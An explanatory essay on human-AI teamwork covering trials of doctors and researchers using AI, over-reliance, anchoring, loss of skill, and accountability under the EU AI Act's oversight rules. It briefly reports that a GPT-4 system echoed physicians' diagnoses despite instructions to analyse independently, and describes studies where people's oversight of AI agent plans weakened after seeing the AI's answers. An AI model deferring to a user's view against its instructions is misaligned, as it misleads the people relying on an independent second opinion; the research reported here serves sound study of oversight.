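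Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve results by changing how physicians used the model. The physician and a customised GPT-4 each assessed the case. The system then listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis, and invited discussion. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's assessment before giving their own and scored 85 per cent. The other 43 gave theirs first and scored 82 per cent after seeing the AI's. The comparison score for physicians without AI was 75 per cent.

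The design clearly seems better than plain access, but it didn't produce synergy. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 per cent, depending on the calculation. Its difference from the pairs was not statistically significant, but the AI's score came from only 30 responses. According to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the 75 per cent figure came from the first answers of the 43 physicians who consulted the AI second, not from a separate group.

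Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's assessment was not always independent of the physician's. In a sample of cases where the AI saw the physician's answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it answered without seeing them. It did this despite instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's views. An AI that repeats the physician's ideas is less likely to be right where the physician is wrong, which removes much of the reason for having two opinions.

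A person and an AI might also do better by dividing the cases instead of both judging each one. Suppose the hundred cases include 60 routine ones, of which the AI gets 59 right and the person 44, and 40 unusual ones, of which the AI gets 31 right and the person 36. Their totals are still 90 and 80. If the AI handles the routine cases and the person handles the unusual ones, together they get 95 right, and neither has to decide when to overrule the other. The difficulty is knowing beforehand which cases are routine. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned sub-tasks in advance. The average effect was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which included zero.

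Most experiments have tested a much narrower kind of collaboration. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (2025) cites a similar finding by Gomez and colleagues that research on joint decisions mostly involves simple patterns of interaction. Participants often have only their own opinion to compare with the AI's. Chanda and colleagues, for example, told the physicians in their study not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other outside sources.

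The researcher with forty papers can check each summary against its paper, which probably makes a big difference. Suppose the summarising tool gets 38 of the 40 right. A researcher who corrects whatever looks implausible would improve on the tool only if they were more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong summary as to spoil a right one. A researcher who compares each summary with its paper will seldom spoil a right one, so catching even one of the two errors would make the pair more accurate than the tool alone. This checking takes time, and using AI can slow doctors down too. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial of 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case.

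Opening the papers helps much less in judging the hypothesis about long journeys. There is no established right answer to whether it deserves a year's work, so nobody can count how often the researcher is right or wrong to overrule the system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the distinction between augmentation and synergy to research and warns that scientists may intervene where the AI already does better, or fail to intervene when the case is unfamiliar to the AI. The warning is sensible, but its statistical support comes from the 2024 meta-analysis, in which about 85 per cent of the effect sizes concerned choices between fixed options.

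### Reasons other than accuracy

Accuracy scores count all errors equally. Suppose each of the four errors the person corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each of the seven the person introduces. The person then prevents 40 units of harm and causes 7, so the pair is the better choice despite its lower accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) make this point about radiology and bail decisions, where rare errors can be extremely harmful. The argument holds only if people catch the most harmful errors, and a trial that reports a single accuracy score cannot show whether they do.

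*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, argues against keeping doctors in charge of cognitive work. In it, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and Vinod Khosla, who invests in AI, argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing. They add that doctors who try to correct a better system will probably make care worse. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that there is more to practising medicine than performing a diagnostic test, as Axios reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

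The trials with written cases mostly support Emanuel and Khosla. Those trials used models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are older than the ones that read the papers for the October meta-analysis, and the more accurate a model is, the harder it is for a doctor to improve on its answer by overruling it. But written cases present tidy information about a single diagnosis. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies in which language models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons. The models did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

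In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that better performance on measurable steps does not necessarily make patients healthier. His example is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without an AI system that commented on their notes. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group as appropriate more often, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in that group and 2.0 per cent in the other.

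Ranji's conclusion that the AI did not affect treatment failure is slightly too strong. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also had no group treated by AI alone, so it can't settle whether doctors should stay in charge. It supports Ranji's broader point that researchers should measure what happens to patients before AI replaces anyone.

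Accountability would remain a reason to keep people in charge even if the AI were more accurate on every kind of case. But in the hundred cases, leaving the final choice to the person means three fewer correct answers, so if the cases are patients, three more of them get a wrong diagnosis.

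## Why do people stop judging for themselves, and what prevents it?

The doctors in those trials who did worse than the AI had mostly kept their own wrong answers. People can also make the opposite mistake of accepting an AI system's wrong output when their own judgement or a check would have done better. Researchers call this over-reliance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Some of this gap reflects help from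 the correct suggestions, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Even so, many of these specialists could presumably have rated the misleading cases more accurately without the suggestions.

### When the AI is wrong

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether people still catch an AI system's errors after seeing its answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) focused on questions where the AI, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. (This is not the Xu who wrote the handbook chapter.) The questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive AI assistants. Some people answered without help, while others first saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

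The AI got 46 of the 122 questions right and 76 wrong. Where it was right, seeing its answers raised people's accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose only from 19.3 to 24.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because when the AI was wrong, participants did no worse overall than people without help. On 15 questions, both suggestions were wrong and most participants answered incorrectly, although most people without help had answered correctly. But on 20 others, most participants missed a correct answer that was on the screen.

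*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) found a clearer loss of accuracy. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and took the most common answer among three people. On questions that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong, that answer was right 36.7 per cent of the time when people had no help and 20.6 per cent when they had seen three candidate answers from Sonnet.

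Sonnet got about 65 of every 100 questions right. Without help, people were right on about 13 of the 35 it got wrong, but after seeing its candidate answers they were right on only about 7. They gained about 5 correct answers on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that people with help gave little more than half as many answers that could have corrected the AI.

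Both teams also tried a different kind of help, in which the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people about the parts where it was unsure. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people working without help.

| Help | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
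| Smaller questions (Xu and colleagues) | −7.7 (not significant) | +1.2 (not significant) |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Smaller questions (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The results on questions the AI got wrong probably differ because Xu and colleagues chose hard questions. Without help, people in that study answered only 19 per cent of those the AI got wrong correctly, so its mistakes could not lower their accuracy much. The smaller questions in Shi's experiment left people less to do than intended. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, the AI had already filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

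Shi and colleagues treat their comparison as observational and do not claim that the help caused the change. On some questions, Sonnet could search the web when they measured its errors but not when it gave advice. Both teams recruited members of the public online, and experts might resist bad suggestions better. Still, the pattern is worrying for human oversight of AI. People without help recognised 89.7 per cent of the unsafe plans in one set, compared with 81.2 per cent for those who saw Sonnet's candidate answers. As the previous section showed, a person adds most to an AI system when the two make different mistakes, and here people's mistakes came to resemble the AI's.

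### Why wrong suggestions persuade

One likely cause is anchoring, in which something people see early pulls their later judgement towards it. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people estimated a quantity after seeing an arbitrary number, the anchor, either before or after the background information. Anchoring was stronger when the anchor came first. The distance from the anchor to the estimate then averaged 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value, compared with 68% when the anchor came later. If the anchor were 100 and the true value 200, those averages would correspond to estimates of about 151 and 168.

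These anchors did not come from an AI system, and unlike AI advice they contained no useful information. For real advice, researchers often calculate how far a person moves towards it:

- Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 per cent, and settles on 50. The weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates for 20 images, then to repeat them two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in view. In a statistical model of this kind of averaging, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate.

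Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but it could also be good sense. Someone with two independent and equally reliable estimates should weight them about equally, and the experts did become more accurate with the AI. Two other findings are more troubling. In about 7 per cent of cases, experts abandoned a correct earlier estimate for a wrong one from the AI, although some might have changed their minds after two weeks even without the AI. They also gave the AI more weight when they had to hurry and were least able to check it.

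Seeing a suggestion first can't be the only reason people accept wrong answers from an AI. Xu and colleagues noticed that people often fixed on the AI's first suggestion and discounted its second, even when the second was right. Shi and colleagues therefore put the candidates in random order and hid the AI's confidence. When the AI's top candidate was wrong but another was right, only 11 per cent of people who chose a listed answer picked the right one on questions about deceptive AI, and 16 per cent on questions about emotional intelligence. The wrong answers themselves, or the reasons the AI gave for them, were persuasive.

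Fluent, confident wording may be one reason people stop judging for themselves. Readers often take fluency as a sign of knowledge, but a language model can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this explanation plausible but found no study that tested it directly. It describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy by similar amounts whichever source was named, so people may be responding to confident advice in general more than to machines.

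People also become less willing to say that they don't know when they receive AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happened even when the advice was wrong. Paying participants for accuracy made them more willing to withhold judgement but barely reduced the effect of the advice. A researcher who might otherwise record a badly reported trial as unclear can more easily forget that option after reading a confident summary of it.

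### The cost of checking

Whether people check a suggestion depends partly on how much work checking takes. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by turning a long text into a specific claim that the reader could look up. Suggestions did the most harm on tedious questions, such as working out whether a long logical expression is true. A careful person could solve these alone, but a suggested answer let people skip the work.

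This may explain why AI helps doctors more with some tasks than others. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a doctor can check a suspicious spot on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Similarly, the researcher with forty papers can open one and confirm in a minute that a trial had sixty pupils, but has to read most of them to check whether together they support the hypothesis about long journeys.

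Accepting answers unchecked can be reasonable from the person's own point of view. Suppose a researcher can check an AI summary in ten minutes and catch any error, while a missed error wastes two hours later. Checking then saves time only if more than one summary in twelve is wrong. If one in twenty is wrong, each check takes ten minutes and saves six on average. The more accurate the AI system, the less reason the researcher has to check any particular summary, even if the researcher is neither lazy nor biased. But this calculation leaves out the harm to readers who rely on the published claim, which may be much greater than the researcher's two lost hours.

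People can also become less vigilant without deciding to. They find it hard to keep looking for something that seldom appears, and an accurate system gives them few errors to find. The closest evidence is an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. On examinations where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent when they worked alone to 39 per cent with the AI. The absence of a warning seems to have reassured them. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, so it shows that people can miss what an AI system misses, but not how their attention changes as errors become rare.

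That gap matters because experiments on over-reliance usually include many errors, so that researchers have something to measure. In Dratsch's experiment, the AI was wrong on 30 per cent of the later cases. If people are more careful with such a system than with one that is wrong once in a hundred cases, the experiments understate the problem. But the experiments could instead overstate it, since people who use a system for months may learn where it fails.

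### Losing a skill, or never learning it

Someone can rely on an AI system sensibly, accepting only its good answers, and still become worse at working without it. Loss of skill is therefore a separate problem from over-reliance, but it can lead to over-reliance, because people need skill to notice that an answer is wrong.

In the best-known study of experienced professionals, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the colonoscopies they still did without AI.

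This looks like skill fading quickly through disuse, but Margondai and colleagues summarise published objections to that interpretation. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

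A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, but nearly all of the apparent gain over their rate before AI disappears once the analysis allows for which doctor did each colonoscopy, because several doctors with low rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

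For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were between 24 per cent lower and 12 per cent higher than before (95 per cent confidence interval). The adjusted Polish estimate for adenomas was 31 per cent lower. The Norwegian result therefore counts against a loss as large as the Polish one, though the two studies measured different things. It may not settle the question, because the AI had not helped these Norwegian doctors, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of six doctors, found that those who trained with AI later performed better without it.

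The evidence that AI can stop people learning something new is stronger. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI on understanding the library's concepts, reading code that used it and finding errors in that code. Those who had used AI scored 17 per cent lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Some spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant.

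Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns of use. In three of them, people relied on the AI to write or repair the code, and average scores ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. In the other three, people asked for explanations or worked to understand what the AI had written, and average scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. The programmers chose their own patterns, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

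The quiz tested the skills a person needs to supervise AI-written code. A programmer who never learns to find errors in a library can't reliably check what an AI system does with it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect within about 15 minutes. In the second experiment, 585 people practised fraction problems, and about half of them had GPT-5 beside the problems with the solutions ready. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On three further problems, the people who had used it solved 71 per cent, against 77 per cent for the others. The gap was larger in the first experiment, 57 against 74 per cent, and people who had used AI skipped more problems. But the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated that gap, and they corrected this in the second experiment.

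Most people with AI in the second experiment said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had practised without AI. People again chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A quarter of an hour is also too short to forget fractions, so the experiment probably measured missed practice and reduced willingness to try rather than gradual loss of skill.

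*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. Students with unrestricted access did better than students without AI during practice, but worse when they later worked alone. A version of the AI designed to guide students towards the answer largely avoided this harm.

People may not notice what they have failed to learn. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with AI advice finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, against 22 for those without it. They showed no reliable advantage when they later played alone, yet they rated their own success higher than the other group did. Those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of −0.31. *How AI Assistance Affects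 Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's speed at solving logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they would do without it. A supervisor who judges a student by AI-assisted work could easily overestimate what the student can do alone.

### What workers report about their own thinking

The most cited evidence from outside the laboratory is a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. According to Margondai and colleagues, those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. As Shen and Tamkin summarise it, the workers also reported making less mental effort when they used these tools.

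The survey relied on people's reports of their own effort, which may be inaccurate. The board-game players badly misjudged themselves after working with AI. Even if the reports are accurate, it is unclear whether trusting the AI led workers to think less. They may have trusted it more on easy tasks that needed little thought, where less effort would be a benefit. The survey also did not measure whether anyone's ability to think critically had declined.

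Older tools also give some reason to doubt a general decline. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Generative AI might be different because it can also compose and reason. Margondai and colleagues regard this as an open question, which seems right because the better trials since 2025 cover tasks lasting minutes or a few months.

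### Judging first and thinking harder

If early suggestions anchor people, they could answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. The doctors in the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues answered first, and bad suggestions hardly ever misled them. But they also kept many wrong answers that GPT-5 could have corrected, so committing to an answer may lead people to keep their mistakes as well as their good judgements. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did slightly worse than those who saw the AI's assessment first.

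Judging first therefore makes most sense when people have knowledge that the AI lacks, or when the AI's errors are especially harmful. Even if judging first does not improve accuracy, a written first answer records what the person thought before the AI could influence them. The researcher who half suspected that long journeys mattered could later show that the idea was their own. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this approach on answers where the AI is confidently wrong, but they did not test it themselves.

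Other designs make people stop and think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary explanations with several of these "cognitive forcing" designs, such as making people decide first or wait for the AI's advice. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most. Companies have little reason to sell a product that users like less. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) notes that most commercial AI writing tools let users accept suggestions in batches. A more demanding tool would require a decision and a written reason for each suggestion, as that study did with 65 students.

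Forcing designs can also help people learn, though so far they mostly seem to prevent harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompted people to consider how they were using an AI assistant. People who received the feedback relied on the assistant for fewer answers. When they later worked without AI, they scored about as well as people who had never had it. This result is better than falling behind, but it gives learners no reason to choose the AI over ordinary practice.

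All these designs take time, which is often what people hoped to save by using AI, and the extra time does not guarantee better judgement. Shi and colleagues found that their forms of help often made people much slower without consistently making them more accurate. For the forty papers, requiring a reason for each of 200 choices of interpretation would take hours, and after the first fifty, people might give reasons as automatically as they would click "accept".

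### Showing uncertainty, reasons and objections

An AI system that states its uncertainty could help people decide which answers to check, but only if it is less confident when it is wrong. Shi and colleagues found that a right answer carried more stated confidence than a wrong one 73 per cent of the time for Sonnet and 68 per cent for Google's Gemini, where chance would be 50 per cent. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the figure for GPT-5-mini was about 50 per cent on questions about deceptive AI, so its confidence did not help identify wrong answers there.

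Suppose two of the forty summaries are wrong and the tool's confidence is as informative as Sonnet's. If the researcher starts with the summaries the tool is least confident about, they should expect to open about ten accurate ones before reaching a particular error, compared with about nineteen if the confidence were uninformative. Stated uncertainty could therefore save a lot of checking, but a researcher who checked only the five summaries with the lowest confidence would probably miss at least one of the two errors. People may also defer more to an answer given with high confidence, which is why Shi and colleagues hid the confidence figures.

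Explanations can lead people to rely on AI when they shouldn't. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that many technical explanations are approximations that a separate method produces after the AI has made its prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A doctor who finds one convincing has learned little about whether the prediction is right. The October meta-analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its answers, but people can improve on average while accepting more of the AI's errors.

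Explanations seem most useful when they point to something the person can check. In an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues describe, people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without its conclusion. A summarising tool could likewise show the passages about attendance and marks from each paper before it offers any view on whether later starts help. The researcher would have to do more of the interpretation, but would have less opportunity to copy the tool's view.

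An AI system might also argue against the person, or against its own suggestion. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the system criticised both its own diagnosis and the physician's, and the physicians improved. The trial did not test the criticism separately, so the criticism may have contributed little to the improvement. Research on debate, in which two sides argue for different answers, has had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a single round of arguments did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models led to more truthful answers. Objections would probably help the researcher most if they named a paper that contradicts the hypothesis, because the researcher could then read it, whereas general warnings about small samples are easy to generate and ignore.

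Training people about AI may not be enough to keep them judging for themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The course did not prevent this harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial could not test that because every physician had taken the course.

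### Practising without AI

Better interfaces can't do much for people who have lost the skill to judge what they see. Regular work without AI is the obvious way to keep that skill, and results from the trials' comparison groups give some support for this. The programmers who learned the library without AI met more errors and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. None of these trials tested how much unaided practice an experienced doctor or researcher needs, or how often.

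Tests without AI can at least show who has the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site that does not enforce restrictions on AI, and linked them to entrants in two supervised international contests that ban it. The patterns suggest that qualifying for these contests favours people who use AI to supplement their practice over those who use it as a substitute. Both groups can produce equally good programs on the site.

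A laboratory could apply the same idea by asking a student to read and summarise five of the forty papers before seeing the AI's summaries. At an hour per paper, this would take most of a working day. Comparing the two sets of summaries would then reveal errors in both and show the supervisor whether the student could have caught the AI's.

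## Who answers for work that a person and an AI system made together?

A student who has read five of the forty papers can answer questions about those five. If the laboratory publishes the hypothesis about long journeys, somebody also has to answer for the other thirty-five, which perhaps only the AI system has read. Putting a name on the work is easier than making sure that the named person could have caught a mistake and can explain the claim when somebody challenges it.

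### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose the published paper reports that a rural trial found a benefit when it found none. A company trained the model behind the summarising tool, a laboratory technician chose its settings, the student checked five summaries, the researcher wrote the paper, and two reviewers approved it. Each of them contributed to the error being published and can blame someone else for it.

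The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this situation in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), long before language models. She identified four barriers to accountability:

- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems to have caused the harm.
- Bugs: people regard errors in software as inevitable, so nobody seems to be at fault for a particular one.
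- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine and stop looking for a person.
- Ownership without liability: companies claim property rights in their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. All four barriers could also protect everyone involved in the mistaken summary from having to answer for it. Language models probably make the second barrier worse, because a developer often cannot trace a false sentence to a faulty line of code and can reasonably reply that every such model makes some mistakes.

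While Nissenbaum worried that nobody would answer for the harm, Madeleine Clare Elish worried in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the wrong person would. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation, which had left them little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

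The pilots did make serious mistakes, and Elish's idea doesn't excuse them altogether. The idea is that an operator can receive far more blame than their share of the control justifies.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes unowned judgements, which are claims or decisions shaped by AI that no person or institution is prepared to explain and stand behind. They can arise even when everyone knows who is formally responsible. Ye's main example is a peer reviewer who submits a model's objections to a paper without being able to evaluate or defend them. The editor knows whom to ask about the objections, but the reviewer cannot answer. Another reviewer might form every judgement independently and use AI only to improve the wording. A form that records only whether a reviewer used AI would not distinguish between the two.

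Ye sees this as related to the moral crumple zone, but the two need different remedies. Elish's pilots had little control over how the automation had prepared them, so part of the blame belongs with the people who designed and managed it. Ye's reviewer could have read the paper but didn't, so it would be a mistake to move the blame from the reviewer to the AI company.

### When is it fair to hold someone responsible?

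It seems fair to hold a person fully accountable for an AI-assisted result only if they had enough knowledge to judge the output, enough time to check it, the authority to reject it, and the means to explain the decision afterwards. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes similar conditions for people who oversee AI systems. They need causal power over what happens, "epistemic access" to the relevant facts, self-control, and fitting intentions (roughly, trying to do the job they were given). These conditions are meant for preventing harm, which is probably why they don't include being able to explain the decision later.

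Even experts can lack the knowledge they need to answer for their work. Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, asked 15 researchers to think aloud while they used AI tools to explore literature and develop research questions. Because the tools' tone was uniformly confident, the researchers found it difficult to tell which outputs needed the most scrutiny. They also had trouble establishing where the content came from, and their workarounds often added mental work. The study shows that someone can accept responsibility for a claim without knowing where it is weak, though a sample of 15 people, most of them doctoral students, is too small and narrow to show how common the problem is.

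Suppose an official has to approve 60 AI recommendations about welfare benefits in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. The official can properly check only 24 of them. If one of the other 36 is wrong, the manager who set the quota had more influence over the result than the official who signed it. The official may also have the authority to override the system but have to justify each override in writing, while accepting a recommendation takes one click. The extra work discourages officials from using that authority.

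A person who chooses to give up one of these conditions has a much weaker excuse. The researcher with the forty papers chose the deadline and decided not to read them. If a head of department had demanded forty summaries by the evening, the head would share the responsibility.

### What Article 14 requires

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this problem by requiring human oversight. The best-known rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing and border control. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people assigned to the task must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

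- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The organisations that use the systems have duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover some of the conditions for fair accountability better than others:

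| What the person needs | For the forty papers | In the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing which kinds of paper the tool tends to misread | Understanding the system's limits and interpreting its output (Article 14); competence and training (Article 26) |
| Time | Hours set aside for opening the papers | No explicit requirement, though "necessary support" could include it |
| Authority | Freedom to discard the hypothesis | Power to override or stop the system (Article 14); authority within the organisation (Article 26) |
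| Means to explain | Notes on why each trial got its weight | Not in Article 14; Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation |

The comparison with research is only an analogy, because the Act does not list summarising papers on school hours as a high-risk use.

None of these duties applies yet, so nobody can say how well Article 14 works. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved the date for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028.

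*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and that the Act's drafting history does not explain why. Laux and Ruschemeier also see a mismatch between the causes of the bias and the way the Act divides responsibility. The developer has to make awareness of the bias possible, but a hurried official may over-rely on a system because of a workload that only the employer controls. Awareness may not help much anyway, since the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when the AI's suggestions contained errors.

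Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them misses 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 9 per cent get past both. But both check the same suggested match and may be misled by the same resemblance, so the figure could be much closer to 30 per cent. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match can do particularly serious harm in those areas.

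### Could oversight rules make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the overseeing that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because a government agency can defend a questionable system by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. Vendors and agencies can then avoid accountability when the system causes harm.

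One of Green's cases is that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after facial-recognition software matched his driving-licence photograph to a shoplifting suspect. The police blamed poor detective work. The detectives probably deserved some of that blame, but it drew attention away from the department's decision to use the software. This is an example of Elish's crumple zone, but here the promise of human review had also helped get the system adopted.

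Green wants institutional oversight to replace human oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

One reply from defenders of oversight is that it can work under the right conditions, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* finds most of its conditions reflected in Articles 14 and 26. Green's generalisation is also somewhat too broad, since the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people who were better than the AI at a task did improve on its results. But if oversight works only under certain conditions, most of Green's argument still holds, and an agency should have to show that its officials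 meet those conditions. Article 14 requires systems that people *can* oversee, but it does not require a test of whether they do.

Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, identifies three arguments for human oversight in the literature: that it reduces bias and error, that it makes a person accountable where an AI system cannot be liable, and that it brings empathy and attention to individual circumstances. The article concludes that the Act only partly puts these aims into practice. The argument from accountability isn't fully sufficient on its own, because it can leave an official accountable for errors that no one in that position could detect, which is the situation Elish describes.

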